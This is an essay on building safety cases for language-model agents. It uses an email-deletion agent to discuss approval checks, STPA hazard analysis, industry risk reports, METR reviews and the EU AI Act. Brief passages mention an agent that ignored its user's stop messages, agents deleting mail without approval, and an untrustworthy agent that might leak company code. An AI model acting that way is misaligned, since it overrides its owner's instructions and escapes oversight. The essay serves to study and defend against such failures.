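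Wang, Wu and colleagues propose deciding which sources an action requires without regard to which ones the software finds. A required policy still counts as a requirement if it is missing or has expired. The check can then admit the action, reject it because a requirement has clearly failed, or leave it unresolved because necessary information is unavailable. An unresolved action doesn't go ahead. For the email agent, a failed search of the legal holds would stop the deletion, whereas a simpler check might treat an empty reply as "no holds".

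The approval must also match the exact action. For example, an approval to remove one person from a group can't authorise removing someone else, even if the policy engine correctly decides that the second removal is allowed.

The method depends on a complete list of required sources. If nobody has listed the legal department as an authority, the check can't detect that the department should have been consulted. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that a conventional policy engine with well-designed software around it could catch the same omission.

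They tested the idea on 72 scenarios with two existing policy engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar. Of the 144 results, 111 matched expectations, but the check admitted the action in only six of those, so the experiment is better evidence that the method stops bad requests than that it lets good ones through. A later review found that the check would still admit an otherwise valid payment request if someone removed a field naming the target. The researchers had built a second implementation to compare with the first, and it contained the same error. The paper comes from a security company and describes its results as limited.

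The employee who approves a deletion also relies on information that software has put together. If the agent asks "Delete 40 newsletters?" and one of the emails is an invoice, the employee may approve without knowing about the invoice, and the tool will then find a genuine approval that covers it. The approval screen should therefore show senders and subjects from the mail server, not the agent's description of the emails.

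### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards like these. STPA treats accidents as a problem of control, so it can find dangers in a system whose parts all work as designed. A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a brief signal from the landing legs as they unfolded. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software had both worked as specified.

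STPA has four stages. The analyst names the losses and hazards to prevent, draws the system as controllers and the things they control, lists the control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could happen. Each controller, whether a person or a program, chooses its actions using a "process model", its picture of the current state of what it controls. Accidents often happen when the process model is wrong. For a language-model agent, most of the process model is in the context, so STPA is well suited to analysing failures of context assembly.

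The hazard here is that an email is deleted without its owner's consent. The owner controls the agent, the agent controls the email tool, and the tool controls the mailbox. In STPA, a control action can be unsafe in four ways.

| Type of unsafe action | For the action "delete" |
|---|---|
| Someone or something takes it when it is unsafe | The tool deletes an email that the approval doesn't cover |
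| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The tool deletes an email after the owner has withdrawn approval |
| It goes on too long or stops too soon | A looping command keeps deleting after the owner has written "stop" |
| It doesn't happen when needed | An email the owner wanted to delete remains, which is a different hazard |

The timing row points to an accident that the four original claims would not cover. On Monday, the owner approves the deletion of a supplier conversation that contains only advertisements. The approval record identifies the conversation, not the individual emails. On Tuesday, the supplier replies in the same conversation with an invoice. On Wednesday, the agent carries out the approved deletion, which also removes the invoice.

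The model had the rule in its context and obeyed it, and the tool found a valid approval with the right conversation number. The mail service grouped the messages as it always does. Each part met its specification, but the owner never agreed to delete the invoice. The new requirement is that an approval must list individual emails, and the tool must refuse to delete any email not on the list. The safety case should include this as a separate claim, with a test in which new mail arrives between approval and deletion.

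Researchers have started to apply STPA to language models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. It aims to show how STPA could inform a safety case or check the case's coverage. The paper is concerned with an agent that may be untrustworthy, but the email agent could lose the invoice even if its model behaved well.

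*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) comes closer to context assembly. It applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call, governing instructions that change between runs, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. The changing instructions resemble the fault behind Grok's posts in July 2025.

### What companies and governments cover

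OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The reviews assess the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, limiting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring.

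None of these layers checks that the model has received the right instructions and documents, but some would still help the email agent. OpenAI asks staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to have software review risky actions and send them back to the user, which is a form of tool check. It also tests new models by replaying records of earlier Codex work, so the models may encounter some of the faulty contexts that occur in practice. The emergency stop acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Yue needed something similar when her agent ignored her messages.

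Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has much of the structure of a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the company's analysis of threats is sufficient. The report also covers "context-dependent misalignment", but this means a model that misbehaves only in some situations. An agent that deletes emails because a summary dropped a rule needn't be misaligned. No top-level claim concerns whether agents receive the right information, which is understandable in a report about catastrophic risks.

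METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no logs or contexts to examine, so they could not have found a fault in context assembly unless the report described it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

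A review by METR (2026) in May shows why outside readers are useful. It examined another section of Anthropic's previous report, which covered the risk that a model could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". A tool that treats an empty reply as "no legal holds" makes the same mistake.

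UK AISI has worked on safety cases since 2024. Its researchers helped sketch arguments that a model is incapable of serious harm, or that safeguards would stop an untrustworthy one. Both kinds of argument start from what a model could do or might try to do, so neither is designed to catch a lost instruction. More recently, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with companies on practices that could later become formal standards, though the institute does not intend to impose requirements on developers.

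A safety case that mentions the harness may still treat it only as a source of extra ability. Buhl and colleagues give an example that allows for a year of improvements from better prompting and surrounding software, after which the developer must write a new case. That is sensible for judging whether a model could become dangerous, but the email agent's harness could also make the agent less safe by losing a rule.

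### Models and systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places some duties on the developers of models and others on the providers of systems built with them. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to the companies that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this division and covers "general-purpose models with systemic risk".

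Most of the Act's duties on systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, build in automatic logging, and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

The duties on systems come closer to covering context assembly, since a provider could hardly manage the risks of an agent without considering what it reads. But the Act does not require logs to contain the exact text sent to the model, and an agent that tidies inboxes would probably not be high-risk. The developer of the agent's model would have to document it, but nobody would have to show that the rule about deletions survives compaction.

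### Confirmation bias and unforeseen hazards

Leveson is also a prominent critic of safety cases. She has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

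The company can partly guard against this bias by writing down in advance what would defeat each claim. It could also ask someone outside the project to argue the opposite claim, that the agent will delete an email without approval, and reward that person for finding a way. The outsider needs access to the saved contexts and the mail server's log, because a reviewer who reads only the finished case will miss what it leaves out. Checks can also be less independent than they seem, as when the two implementations in *Beyond Policy Engines* shared an error.

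Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

A safety case can also omit a hazard that nobody thought of. STPA reduces this risk by making the analyst go through every control action, and it found the lost invoice. But it covers only the system as drawn, so if the diagram leaves out the legal holds, the analysis will probably miss them too.

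The company can prepare for unknown causes by checking for unapproved deletions directly. Comparing the mail server's log with the approvals every night would reveal them whatever the cause, provided that each approval lists individual emails. Keeping deleted emails recoverable for 90 days would give the owner time to get them back. When the comparison finds a mismatch, the company should withdraw the agent's access to the delete tool until someone has found the cause and corrected the safety case.
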